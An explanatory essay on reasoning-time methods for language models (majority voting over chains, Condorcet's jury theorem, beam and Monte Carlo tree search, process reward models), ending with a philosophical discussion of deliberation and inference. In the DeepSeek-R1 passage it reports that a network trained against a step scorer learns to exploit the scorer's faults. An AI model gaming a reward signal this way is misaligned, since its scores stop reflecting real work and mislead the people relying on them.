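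Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On a set of 500 competition problems, the larger Qwen model's index rose from 0.30 to 0.49, while the number of different answers it gave fell from 542 to 334. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they failed on different problems in the two settings, and the harder problems they still got wrong might simply produce more uniform mistakes. To check this, Althoubi repeated the test on problems that produced at least two errors in both settings. One comparison had too few such problems to use, and the index rose in the other nine.

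A reasoning model's errors are harder to outvote, which ought to make voting less useful, but there are also fewer problems on which outvoting them matters. The vote is rarely wrong when most chains are right. It can go wrong when fewer than half are right, and with reasoning on, the share of such problems fell from 37% to 14% on average.

On the competition problems the two effects roughly cancelled. Going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for the reasoning models and for the others. On problems where most chains failed, the vote was still right 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The difference is in the expected direction but, as Althoubi says, could be due to chance. There is good evidence that errors are concentrated, but how much this reduces the vote's accuracy is still uncertain.

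### Condorcet's theorem and one network's votes

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. Under these conditions, a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

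Sampled chains can violate the independence condition even though, unlike human jurors, they cannot influence one another. As the entry explains, voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors if the same causes act on them, such as shared evidence or concepts. Chains from one network share the question, the prompt and every weight. If the network tends to read "keeps 4 for its own café" as irrelevant, it will probably do so in many of the runs, so seeing one chain fail is a reason to expect the next to fail as well. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" among human voters, and samples of one network share far more than citizens do.

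Suppose a network answers many yes-or-no questions. Each chain has a 0.8 chance of being right on 70% of them and a 0.3 chance on the other 30%, which are misleading, so a single chain is right 65% of the time. If 101 independent voters each had a 65% chance of being right on every question, their majority would almost never be wrong. But a vote over 101 of the network's chains is right only about 70% of the time, because most chains get the misleading questions wrong, and drawing more chains doesn't improve that.

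The chains are independent once we fix the question and the network, since each is a separate draw from the same distribution. But the condition that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong then fails on the misleading questions, where a chain's chance of being right is below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension in jury theorems. Holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters do better than chance in every case. In a revised theorem that allows for misleading cases, a very large group is only "as good as the facts" it votes on. For a network, the equivalent limit is the share of questions on which the right answer is its most probable one.

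There is a formula for how little the extra votes add. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if γ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, the result of n votes is about as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. This never exceeds 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the example with misleading questions the correlation is 0.23, and a thousand chains are worth about four. The formula describes how much the share of votes fluctuates, which is not quite the same thing as accuracy. If every question leaned the right way, even correlated votes would reach the truth in the end.

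Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 chains for each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the vote's expected accuracy with that of a single chain on each question. For a small Qwen model, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For a small Llama model, it also raised the average but lowered accuracy on 65.7%. The averages rose because the gains, though less common, were larger. With Qwen, voting lowered accuracy by 47 points on the worst question and raised it by as much as 66 points on a few others. Both models are weak by current standards, and Llama's accuracy was close to chance, so the proportions would differ for a stronger model.

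Solutions from different models should share fewer mistakes than solutions from one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions per problem. Four models from different companies, including Qwen3, then solved each problem once and voted. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, a vote among Qwen3's own solutions got 11 right and the mixed panel got 17, which were all the problems that at least one of the 12 solutions had got right. Liu also tested panels matched for accuracy, in case the first panel had won because its other members were better at mathematics, and still attributes the gain to the models making different mistakes. On graduate science questions, the panel's lead was under three points and could be chance. The models sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer there, which counting votes cannot detect.

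Mixing models does not always help. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that groups of different models did much worse than 40 samples from a single model, probably because the weaker models pulled the result down. Models from different makers can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies a panel of nine models that label texts and estimates that their votes are worth only two independent ones.

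### Agreeing on the answer, disagreeing on the reasons

Suppose a loop samples three reasoning chains to decide whether a bridge is safe. The bridge is safe only if the steel is sound and the load is within the limit. All three chains apply that rule correctly.

| | Is the steel sound? | Is the load within the limit? | Is the bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain 2 | Yes | No | No |
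| Chain 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Self-consistency counts the last column and returns "unsafe" by two to one. If the loop instead took a majority vote on each premise and then applied the rule, it would return "safe" from the same three chains. Neither reason for "unsafe" has a majority. The steel passes in two of the three chains, the load passes in two, and the two chains that end in "unsafe" give different reasons.

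Judges on multi-member courts have run into the same problem, which List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the "doctrinal" or "discursive" paradox. If a group votes on every proposition separately, its combined judgements can contradict each other, as they do in the bottom row of the table. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it must accept any consistent set of individual judgements, give every voter equal weight and treat all the propositions alike. Self-consistency does not meet the last condition, because it counts votes on the conclusion but not on the premises.

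Voting on the premises can be more reliable than voting on the conclusion when each chain is better than chance on each premise. Suppose the bridge is safe and each chain judges each premise correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the other. A chain says "safe" only if it gets both premises right, which has probability 0.36. With enough chains, the vote on conclusions is almost certain to say "unsafe", while the votes on the premises are almost certain to be right. If the steel is bad and the load is fine, a chain says "safe" with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and both procedures reach the right verdict. An engineer may still prefer the vote on conclusions, because two of the three chains report a fault and a wrong "safe" does more harm than a wrong "unsafe", which a count of answers doesn't take into account.

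In practice, a loop could seldom vote on premises, because chains often don't share the same steps. The chains in the bridge example answer the same two questions, but in the bakery problem chain A goes through 13, chain B through 7 and chain C through 32, so they have no common list of steps to vote on. Their different routes make their agreement on 18 better evidence, because there are fewer ways for one mistake to spoil all three. But the loop would count three copies of chain A in the same way, and it would also count a chain that reached 18 by luck. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that because chains' errors can be correlated, a system should examine the reasoning itself and not rely only on how many chains reach each answer.

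### A leaning or a tally?

On one view, the vote revealed the network's existing tendency to answer 18. On the other, 18 is the result of a tally that no part of the system has considered.

The case for a leaning starts from P(18) = 0.40, which the weights, the question and the sampling settings fix before anyone draws a chain. The vote only measures it. Samanta and colleagues call the probability of the most likely answer the model's "internal consensus". This consensus is hard to see in any single chain, because by the end of nearly every chain the model puts almost all its probability on one answer. Bahuguna found that even when a chain disagreed with the majority, his Qwen model typically gave that chain's answer at least 700 million times the probability of the next option. Althoubi found that the spread of answers across chains separated right from wrong answers fairly well for all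 eight models, whereas uncertainty at the answer token did so only on some benchmarks.

So the leaning is real in the sense that it is measurable and informative, but it is less clear whether it belongs to the network alone. If we lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the original bakery example, the vote converges on 26, although the weights and the question are the same and only the temperature, which a developer chose, has changed. To simplify the calculation, we can treat each line of working as one token and assume that only the opening line and the step after 16 − 3 = 13 are uncertain. Halving the temperature then squares and rescales each probability, so chain D rises from 0.30 to 0.65 and the total for 18 falls from 0.40 to 0.29.

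The majority answer also depends on the prompt and settings. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the order of the options in multiple-choice questions cut the majority's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. Part of the apparent agreement on an answer was a preference for a position on the list. Althoubi's own comparison shows that the same weights produce different distributions of answers with reasoning on and off. It is therefore more accurate to speak of a network's leaning under a given prompt and settings. People's opinions also shift with the wording of a question, so this does not show that the network has no leaning, but there may be no single view for the vote to reveal as "what the network really thinks".

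A developer can make the leaning more permanent by training on it. Samanta and colleagues had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model to prefer chains that ended in the majority answer. Without being given any correct answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 58% to 77%. After such training, one chain is more likely to give the answer that previously took a group to reach. The copies exchanged arguments, so this was more than a vote, but Samanta and colleagues treat training on a plain vote as a special case of the same method. In the swapped bakery problem, such training would teach the network to answer 26.

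A vote over finished reasoning chains counts only their final answers, which supports the view that the result is a mere tally. If the working were deleted, or moved from one chain to another, the vote would come out the same. The reasons therefore have no effect on the choice at the moment of selection. A model grading the solutions could well give different marks after either change, because the working is part of its input.

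The reasons in a chain do have an effect before the count, since a chain that writes "16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9" is much more likely to end in 18 than one that skips the café. Because reasons shape the answers being counted, supporters of the leaning view can fairly say that the tally is indirectly sensitive to reasons. They can also fairly say that a jury's secret ballot works the same way, and we still say that the jury reached a verdict even if no juror counted the slips.

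Jurors usually deliberate before they vote, and the comparison with a jury leaves this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides group decisions into a stage of deliberation, in which members form or revise their views and may share their sources, and a stage of aggregation, in which a rule combines the results. In self-consistency, the network generates each chain separately, and the loop then counts the answers. A chain that omits the café is never checked against the other chains in the batch that include it. A loop could paste the losing chains and the tally into a new prompt and have the network write a verdict on them, but plain self-consistency stops at the count and never passes it to the network.

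## What changes when the loop prunes unfinished reasoning?

Best-of-n and voting both wait until every chain has reached an answer, although many chains fail well before then. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write three-step chains for a hundred fairly hard games. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step. A loop that scores unfinished chains can drop these early and use its computing power on the others.

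Pruning unfinished chains can greatly reduce the number of steps the network has to write. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the network gets each one right half the time. A complete chain is then right once in 1,024 draws on average, so finding one by drawing complete chains takes about 10,000 steps. If a perfect scorer checks each step and the loop redraws only the failures, each step takes two draws on average, for a total of 20. Real scorers make mistakes, and few problems divide so neatly into steps, but this potential reduction is the main reason to intervene before a chain is finished.

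### Keeping the best few

The loop first needs a unit to work with. Yao and colleagues call it a "thought", which may be a word, an equation or a paragraph of planning, depending on the task. It should be small enough for the network to offer several different ones and large enough for a scorer to judge. Beam search over thoughts then works as follows:

1. For every partial chain it is keeping, the loop has the network write several possible next thoughts.
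2. A scorer gives each extended chain a value.
3. The loop keeps the b chains with the highest values, whichever chains they grew from, and drops the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until the chains reach an answer, and returns the best one.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) explains that an older kind of beam search works on tokens and ranks candidates by their probability under the network. With b = 1, it would return 26 in the bakery problem. In the newer kind, the scorer can rank a less probable line above a more probable one.

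For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to score its own steps. After each step, GPT-4 is given the remaining numbers and rates whether they can still make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Each candidate is rated three times, so if the verdicts count 2, 1 and 0 points, it can score at most 6. Here is a small search on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 with b = 2. The scores are invented, but the fourth column is correct.

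| Step | Operation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Score | Loop's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes | 6 | Keep |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes | 5 | Keep |
| 1 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes | 3 | Drop |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | 2 | Drop |
| 1 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No | 1 | Drop |
| 2, after 13 − 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes | 6 | Keep |
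| 2, after 13 − 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | No | 0 | Drop |
| 2, after 10 − 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Yes | 6 | Keep |
| 2, after 10 − 4 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | No | 0 | Drop |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Done | | Return |

The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. One of the lines dropped at step 1 would also have worked, since (9 − 3) × 4 = 24. Dropping it was a mistake, but the search still reached 24 because two other good lines survived.

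After step 2, both places in the beam hold the same two numbers, reached in a different order, so the loop now processes the same position twice. In a number game, a line of code could detect this, but recognising that two differently worded chains have reached the same point is a general problem that Sharon lists as still open.

### The results of 2023

| Method, with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
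| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Beam search, keeping 1 | 45% |
| Beam search, keeping 5 | 74% |

Yao and colleagues also found that at least one of 100 chains was right in 49% of the games. This coverage is the most that even a perfect scorer could achieve by choosing among those finished chains, so better selection among them can't explain the 74%. By pruning early, the loop got the network to write solutions that it had not produced in 100 independent attempts. Per game, the loop generated about 5,500 tokens against 6,700 for the 100 chains, but it cost 74 cents against 47.

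The search's success seems to depend mostly on the proposals. When the older GPT-3.5 both proposed and scored, the search solved 19% of games. It solved 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 scored, and 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 scored. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they paired generators and verifiers of different sizes.

These figures are dated, because they come from a May 2023 model that wrote short chains of reasoning. The task also suits the method unusually well, since one bad first step ruins a game and is often easy to spot from the remaining numbers. On 100 school mathematics problems, a simpler version of the search raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90%.

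### Going back

Unlike beam search, depth-first search can return to a chain it has dropped. The loop follows the most promising thought at each step until it reaches an answer or the scorer rates the position below a threshold. If the rating is too low, the loop abandons everything that would have followed from that position, goes back to the previous one and tries the next option there.

Yao and colleagues used pruning on 5×5 crosswords with ten clues each. The loop prompts GPT-4 five times for words to fill in, with a confidence level for each, and sorts the words by confidence. After each word is placed, the loop prompts GPT-4 to check whether every remaining clue still has an answer that fits. If the letters so far leave "tm_s_" for the clue "To heap", GPT-4 should label the clue impossible, and the loop backtracks. A search stops after 100 steps and returns the fullest grid it reached.

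Over 20 puzzles, this got 60% of words right and solved four puzzles completely, while a single chain got 15.6% of words right. Without going back to earlier positions, the search got only 20% right. That version kept filling in the most promising clue for at most 20 steps, overwriting earlier words if necessary. The shorter limit may explain part of the drop, but overwriting a word clearly works much less well than returning to the position before it.

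### Monte Carlo tree search

In depth-first search, the loop goes back only when the scorer condemns the current line. Monte Carlo tree search instead revisits the whole tree again and again, and divides its effort according to how each branch has done so far. It made its name in games. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, trace the line from a 2006 algorithm by Kocsis and Szepesvári to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in Go and chess. Each round has four phases:

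1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the loop walks down the tree it has built so far. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest selection value, until it arrives at a partial chain that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The network writes several possible next thoughts from there.
3. **Evaluation.** A scorer estimates how good the new partial chains are. Alternatively, the network writes one of them out to the end and the loop checks the answer.
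4. **Backpropagation.** The loop carries the result back up the path, updating the average score and the visit count of every branch it passed through.

The classic selection value, from the algorithm of 2006, is

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

Q is the average result of the n rounds that went through this branch, N is the number of rounds that reached the fork, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant the developer chooses. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches the loop has rarely tried. A branch's second term grows slowly while the loop takes other branches. If n is zero, the second term is infinite, so the loop tries every branch once before it repeats any.

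Suppose ten rounds have reached a fork. Branch A has an average of 0.7 over eight rounds, and branch B has 0.4 over two. With c = 1, A's value is 0.7 + √(2.30/8) = 1.24 and B's is 0.4 + √(2.30/2) = 1.47, so the loop goes to B although its average is lower. If that round scores 0, B's average falls to 0.27 and its value to 1.16. A's value is now 1.25, so the loop goes back to A. With c = 0.1, it would have stayed with A throughout. How long the system keeps exploring an unpromising branch therefore depends on c, which a person sets.

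When the rounds run out, the AlphaZero version of the loop picks the next step at random, with higher odds for branches that it visited more often. During the rounds, it also multiplies the second term of the selection value by the probability that the network gives the step, so steps with low probability get fewer rounds.

### Scoring single steps

All these methods have to score unfinished work, but Cobbe and colleagues' verifier learned only from final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead trained a scorer on individual steps, called a process reward model. People marked each line of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The scorer learned to output, after each line, the probability that the line is correct. A solution's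 score is the product of these probabilities, which is the scorer's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. In the bakery example, if the two lines of chain D get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.20, the chain scores about 0.20.

Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions rather than pruning unfinished ones. Their scorer, trained on labels for individual steps, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It beat both voting and a scorer trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The two scorers had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical sets, and the scorer trained on step labels still did better.

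A step scorer can score a chain before it is finished, which makes it an obvious choice for beam search. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 60.6% alone on 500 competition problems and 76.2% with a beam of eight and a process reward model. A Qwen model ten times larger scored 80.3% alone. In the paper's other experiments with the small model, the step scorer has 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the generator. If this experiment used the same scorer, some of the gain probably comes from mathematics that the scorer had learned and the generator had not.

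A correct step isn't always a promising one. For example, "4 + 9 = 13" is correct arithmetic but loses the game. Lightman and colleagues partly addressed this by letting their labellers mark a valid but poor suggestion as neutral. Other loops use a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. Ugadiarov and colleagues train theirs on the network's own solutions, labelled by whether each reached a correct answer.

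A value of this kind depends on what the network usually does next. In the bakery problem, "16 − 3 = 13" is a correct and useful first step, but the network then leaves out the café's loaves two times in three, so an accurate value model would score that line only 1/3. The value model may rank a good step low because the network often makes a mistake after it, and the low score is useful if the same network has to finish the chain.

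### When the scorer prunes the right path

In best-of-n, if the scorer wrongly rejects a correct chain, the full chain is still among the discarded ones, where a researcher can find it. If the loop prunes a correct chain halfway through, the network never generates the second half. This makes search errors harder to tell from scoring errors. Stambler could separate the two because he listed every possible answer. Under pruning, a scoring error halfway through looks the same from the outside as the network being unable to produce the answer.

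Such errors also accumulate over successive steps. Suppose only one path through the tree leads to the answer, and the scorer has a one-in-ten chance of pruning it at each of ten steps. The path survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A scorer with the same error rate that scored only finished chains would have one chance to reject the correct chain rather than ten. A wider beam helps, as it did in the Game of 24 example, unless the surviving chains all share the fault.

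In the crossword experiments, pruning improved results overall but kept the search from solving some puzzles. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as the scorer, sometimes judged a word impossible when the grid was in fact solved. For example, it took the correct answer "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". When they ran the search again without pruning, it reached the correct grid in four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the search with pruning had failed to solve within its 100 steps. But the unpruned search got fewer words right overall, 41.5% against 60%, and its rule for choosing which grid to return picked only one of the four correct ones.

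A scorer may misjudge a step because it lacks knowledge or because the problem is unlike those it was trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that process reward models typically do badly on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *VeriGate* (2026) describes these scorers as trained on imperfect labels and vulnerable to bias and to a mismatch between their training data and the text they judge. Search would then be least reliable on hard problems, where it could help most.

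This makes the rule for returning to cut branches very important. Beam search cannot recover a branch it wrongly cut, as Sharon points out. Depth-first search can return to earlier positions, but not to a branch it pruned for a low score. In Monte Carlo tree search with the formula above, a low score delays a branch without removing it. The second term would eventually bring the loop back to that branch, but a budget of a few dozen rounds may run out first.

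### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

The best-known report of failure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the researchers tried first. They prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, used a value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over the steps, and trained both models on the solutions the search found. They meant to repeat this cycle so that better models would find better solutions, much as AlphaZero had improved by playing itself.

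The cycle did not scale up. Chess offers a limited set of legal moves at each turn, whereas the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with length. The researchers capped the number of extensions from any position, and the search then tended to get stuck on a line that was better than its neighbours but not good enough. The quality of the solutions also depended on the value model, which guides every step of the search, and the researchers found it hard to train one that judged small steps well. Without a steadily improving value model, the cycle could not keep improving R1 as it had improved AlphaZero.

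The DeepSeek-R1 paper also lists three difficulties with process reward models. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and a network trained against such a scorer learns to exploit its faults. DeepSeek instead trained R1 mainly by rewarding final results, and the model came to check its work and change course within a single long chain of reasoning.

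The failure reported in this appendix concerned tree search as a way of training a model, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that tree search does not work for language models. Guo and colleagues say that tree search can improve answers at the time of use if it has a ready-made value model, and that step scorers are good at guiding a search. They also suggest tree search as a complement to R1, but the figures they give are for voting, which raised R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. Work on training with search continued with *DeepSearch* (2025), which builds a modified form of Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning. Its loop picks the next position to extend from the tree's whole frontier instead of walking down from the question each time.

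### Tree search in 2026

Ugadiarov and colleagues found a fault in the search procedure. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, and compared an AlphaZero-style search with best-of-32, scoring both with the same value model.

| Method | School problems (GSM8K) | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero-style, medium budget | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style, large budget | 53.6% | 82.9% |
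| Revised search, large budget | 58.4% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search got worse with more computing power. In trees that had ended in wrong answers, the researchers found that the loop had concentrated its rounds on a few early favourites. It then chose the most visited branch over alternatives that might have been better. Their revision replaces the selection formula at the top of the tree with a knockout. With eight candidates and 24 rounds, the loop spends one round on each candidate and drops the worse half, then spends two on each of the remaining four and four on each of the last two. This removed the decline. The knockout also prunes permanently, but only after giving every remaining candidate the same number of rounds at each stage.

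The table also shows that tree search's advantage depends on the task. At a medium budget, it beat best-of-32 by 30 points on the Game of 24 but by only three on school problems, where it also generated about twice as much text. Giving one method more computing power can easily skew comparisons like this, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, call for a standard way of reporting the computing power used.

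Other recent work makes the search faster. Monte Carlo tree search is slow because each round depends on the scores from earlier rounds. If eight rounds start at once, they all use the same scores and choose the same branch. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier remedy, counting a round as a visit as soon as it starts, before its result is in. In the example with branches A and B, the first two rounds would go to B, and B's count would then be high enough to send the third to A.

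Their own addition is a rule that stops a whole search when no open branch looks able to reach an acceptable score, and gives the freed capacity to other users' questions. Together these changes cut the waiting time of the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.83, with about the same accuracy. They do not let the system solve problems that slower tree search could not.

The pruning rule drops branches whose first step scored badly, because such branches rarely reach an acceptable score later. But a chain's score in this system is the product of its step scores, so a low first score lowers the total however good the later steps are. The link between low first scores and low final scores therefore doesn't show that the abandoned chains were wrong. Accuracy stayed steady under the rule, which is better evidence that it does little harm.

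Jeong and colleagues did similar work on beam search, where fast chains normally wait for the slowest one to finish each step. For the small Qwen model, this waiting took up roughly 20% to 55% of the running time. Their system lets a chain continue before the others have been scored, then stops it if enough of them score higher. The maximum score is 1.0, and once enough candidates have reached it, the loop keeps those and drops the rest without scoring them, so a line of reasoning can survive because it was scored first.

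### What passes between branches

In best-of-n, the scorer rates reasoning only after the network has finished writing it, so the score cannot affect the text. When the loop prunes unfinished reasoning, the score for one step affects what the network writes next. In the Game of 24, if the scorer rates "4, 4, 10" highly, the network's next prompt contains those numbers. Had it rated "10, 13, 13" higher, the network would have continued from there and could not have reached 24. Because scores influence the reasoning as it is written, the loop can abandon one line, pursue another, and later resume the first where it stopped.

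The information that guides these moves stays almost entirely in the loop. Sharon describes the network as a "stateless" component, which the loop calls only to write a thought or rate a position. When the network extends a path, its prompt does not include the other paths, their scores, or the fact that the loop has just backtracked from a dead end. If GPT-4 works out in one branch of a crossword that a clue needs an obsolete word, it has to work that out again in the next branch. In Monte Carlo tree search, one round affects later ones only through averages and visit counts.

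Some candidates do appear in the same context. For the Game of 24, the network lists its possible next steps in a single reply, so earlier suggestions can influence later ones. The scorer can also compare candidates side by side. Yao and colleagues did this in a task that required the network to write four paragraphs with prescribed last sentences. The network wrote five plans, and the loop put them all into one prompt and asked the network to analyse them and choose the most promising. The loop repeated this vote five times and kept the plan with the most votes, then chose among five finished passages in the same way. In a blind comparison with passages written from a single plan, members of the research team preferred the search's version in 41 cases and the other in 21, and found the remaining 38 about equal.

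Here the network did write out a comparison of rival plans, but the loop keeps only the number of the chosen plan. When the network then writes the passage, its prompt contains the winning plan but not the four losing ones or the reasons for choosing it.

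## What must a process do to count as deliberation?

Whether GPT-4's comparison of five plans was deliberation depends on what counts as deliberation. Philosophers disagree about that, and most of them have had only people in mind. Some accounts are so strict that no present machine could easily qualify, while under others biological evolution almost would.

### Making up one's mind

*Practical Deliberation is Normative* starts from several philosophers' shared definition of deliberation as "a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind" about some question. The paper deals with practical deliberation, which settles what to do, whereas a reasoning chain about loaves of bread settles what is true. Baron (2010), in *Deliberation and Reason*, treats both kinds of question together because in each case a person reflects systematically before committing to a conclusion. In his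 model, the person first chooses how much weight to give each piece of evidence and which method of argument to use, then works out the result.

The definition excludes some ways of trying to settle a question. Someone who meditates in the hope that an answer will come to them may succeed, but they are not deliberating, because they weigh nothing. A shopper facing identical packets of cereal has no reason to prefer any of them, so they can't deliberate about which one to take and have to just pick. A person also can't decide between law school and a job in philosophy by working out what Napoleon would do in their place, because the answer has no bearing on the choice.

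According to *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, to see a fact as bearing on an option is to take it as a reason for or against that option. Deliberation about what to do would then require the concept of a reason, or a close relative such as "ought" or "best". Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, disagrees. He thinks a person can go on deliberating after settling what they have most reason to do, in which case the deliberation must be about something else. *Practical Deliberation is Normative* answers him with two imaginary lists, one of everything that bears on whether a person ought to eat at a certain restaurant and one of everything that bears on whether to eat there. Both lists would contain the same items, such as the low prices and the short walk. This shows that the two questions draw on the same facts, but not that a person must classify those facts as reasons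 in order to use them.

Silverstein suggests that we can respond to a reason as a reason without representing it as one. He distinguishes this from a weaker case, in which a person with a terror of fire hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and it makes them run, but what justifies leaving plays no part in their panic. We therefore attribute the running to the fear and not to the person. Similarly, a scorer may give a high score to a good argument without responding to what makes it good.

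### Deliberation as a tool

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also think of deliberation as something people do voluntarily, but they give it a humbler place. Their target is the view that acting for a reason always involves deliberating. The argument runs as follows:

1. Deliberating is an action. People can start it, put it off or do it badly.
2. Like other voluntary actions, people do it for reasons.
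3. Suppose that nobody can do anything for a reason without deliberating about it first.
4. Then nobody can deliberate for a reason without first deliberating about whether to deliberate, and that earlier deliberation needs another before it, without end.
5. People do deliberate for reasons, and nobody has completed an endless series of deliberations, so the supposition in step 3 is false.

There must therefore be ways of responding to reasons that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and deliberation depends on them. A person who multiplies 9 by 2, for example, does not deliberate about whether to accept 18. On this account, such responses occur throughout ordinary thought and action, and people deliberate to improve on them in difficult cases.

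According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *In Praise of Desire*, the book in which Arpaly and Schroeder make this case, their regress argument is "somewhat inconclusive" because their opponents still have several defences. One is to say that deliberating is a special action that needs no deliberation before it. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that deliberation is a perfectly typical action, so if it can happen without prior deliberation, other actions probably can too.

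The parts of a deliberation need not be deliberations themselves. This weaker conclusion seems safe, and it is enough for judging a loop. A single choice of token or a single "Yes" from a judge involves no weighing, but neither do the smallest steps of human thinking, so this is no objection to a loop. However, Arpaly and Schroeder require those steps to be responses to reasons, and the regress argument provides no way to tell whether a machine's steps are.

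### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's standard example of inference is someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?* (2012), he classes even this quick episode as a conscious, voluntary mental action by the person.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, requires that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion partly because of this. He sets this demanding requirement to secure three features of the notion of inference that we use in judging how rational someone is. The thinker makes the premises their reason for believing the conclusion, the belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly,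 but we don't hold people responsible for it in the same way because it isn't under our control.

Hilary Kornblith requires less. He counts as reasoning any transition between representations that depends on their content, so some animals can reason. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Boghossian replies with the case of a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he has not inferred it, because his fun is not his evidence for the suffering. It's hard to see how Kornblith's definition could exclude this man without adding some condition about whether one thought supports the other.

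Boghossian's requirement faces two regresses of a kind that goes back to Lewis Carroll. First, to take the premises as support, a thinker seems to need a general belief, for example that whenever "P" and "if P then Q" are true, "Q" is true. If the thinker inferred that belief, they must already have taken other premises to support it, and so on. Second, to get from "every argument of this form is good" to "the streets are wet", the thinker has to apply the general belief to the case of the rain, and applying it looks like a further inference that must meet the same requirement.

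Boghossian stops the first regress by appealing to intuition. In basic cases, the thinker has a vivid intuition that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and this intuition isn't inferred from anything. Against the second regress, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. That general intention controls each stroke, although the player doesn't reason from it every time. Most people don't notice themselves taking the premises to support the conclusion when they think quickly. Boghossian says this is because the taking is often tacit, like knowing how to unlock a phone. We stop rehearsing the steps, but we can recover them when the phone doesn't respond.

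Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that moving the process below the level of the person won't stop the regress as long as we keep the requirement. He concludes that we should drop it.

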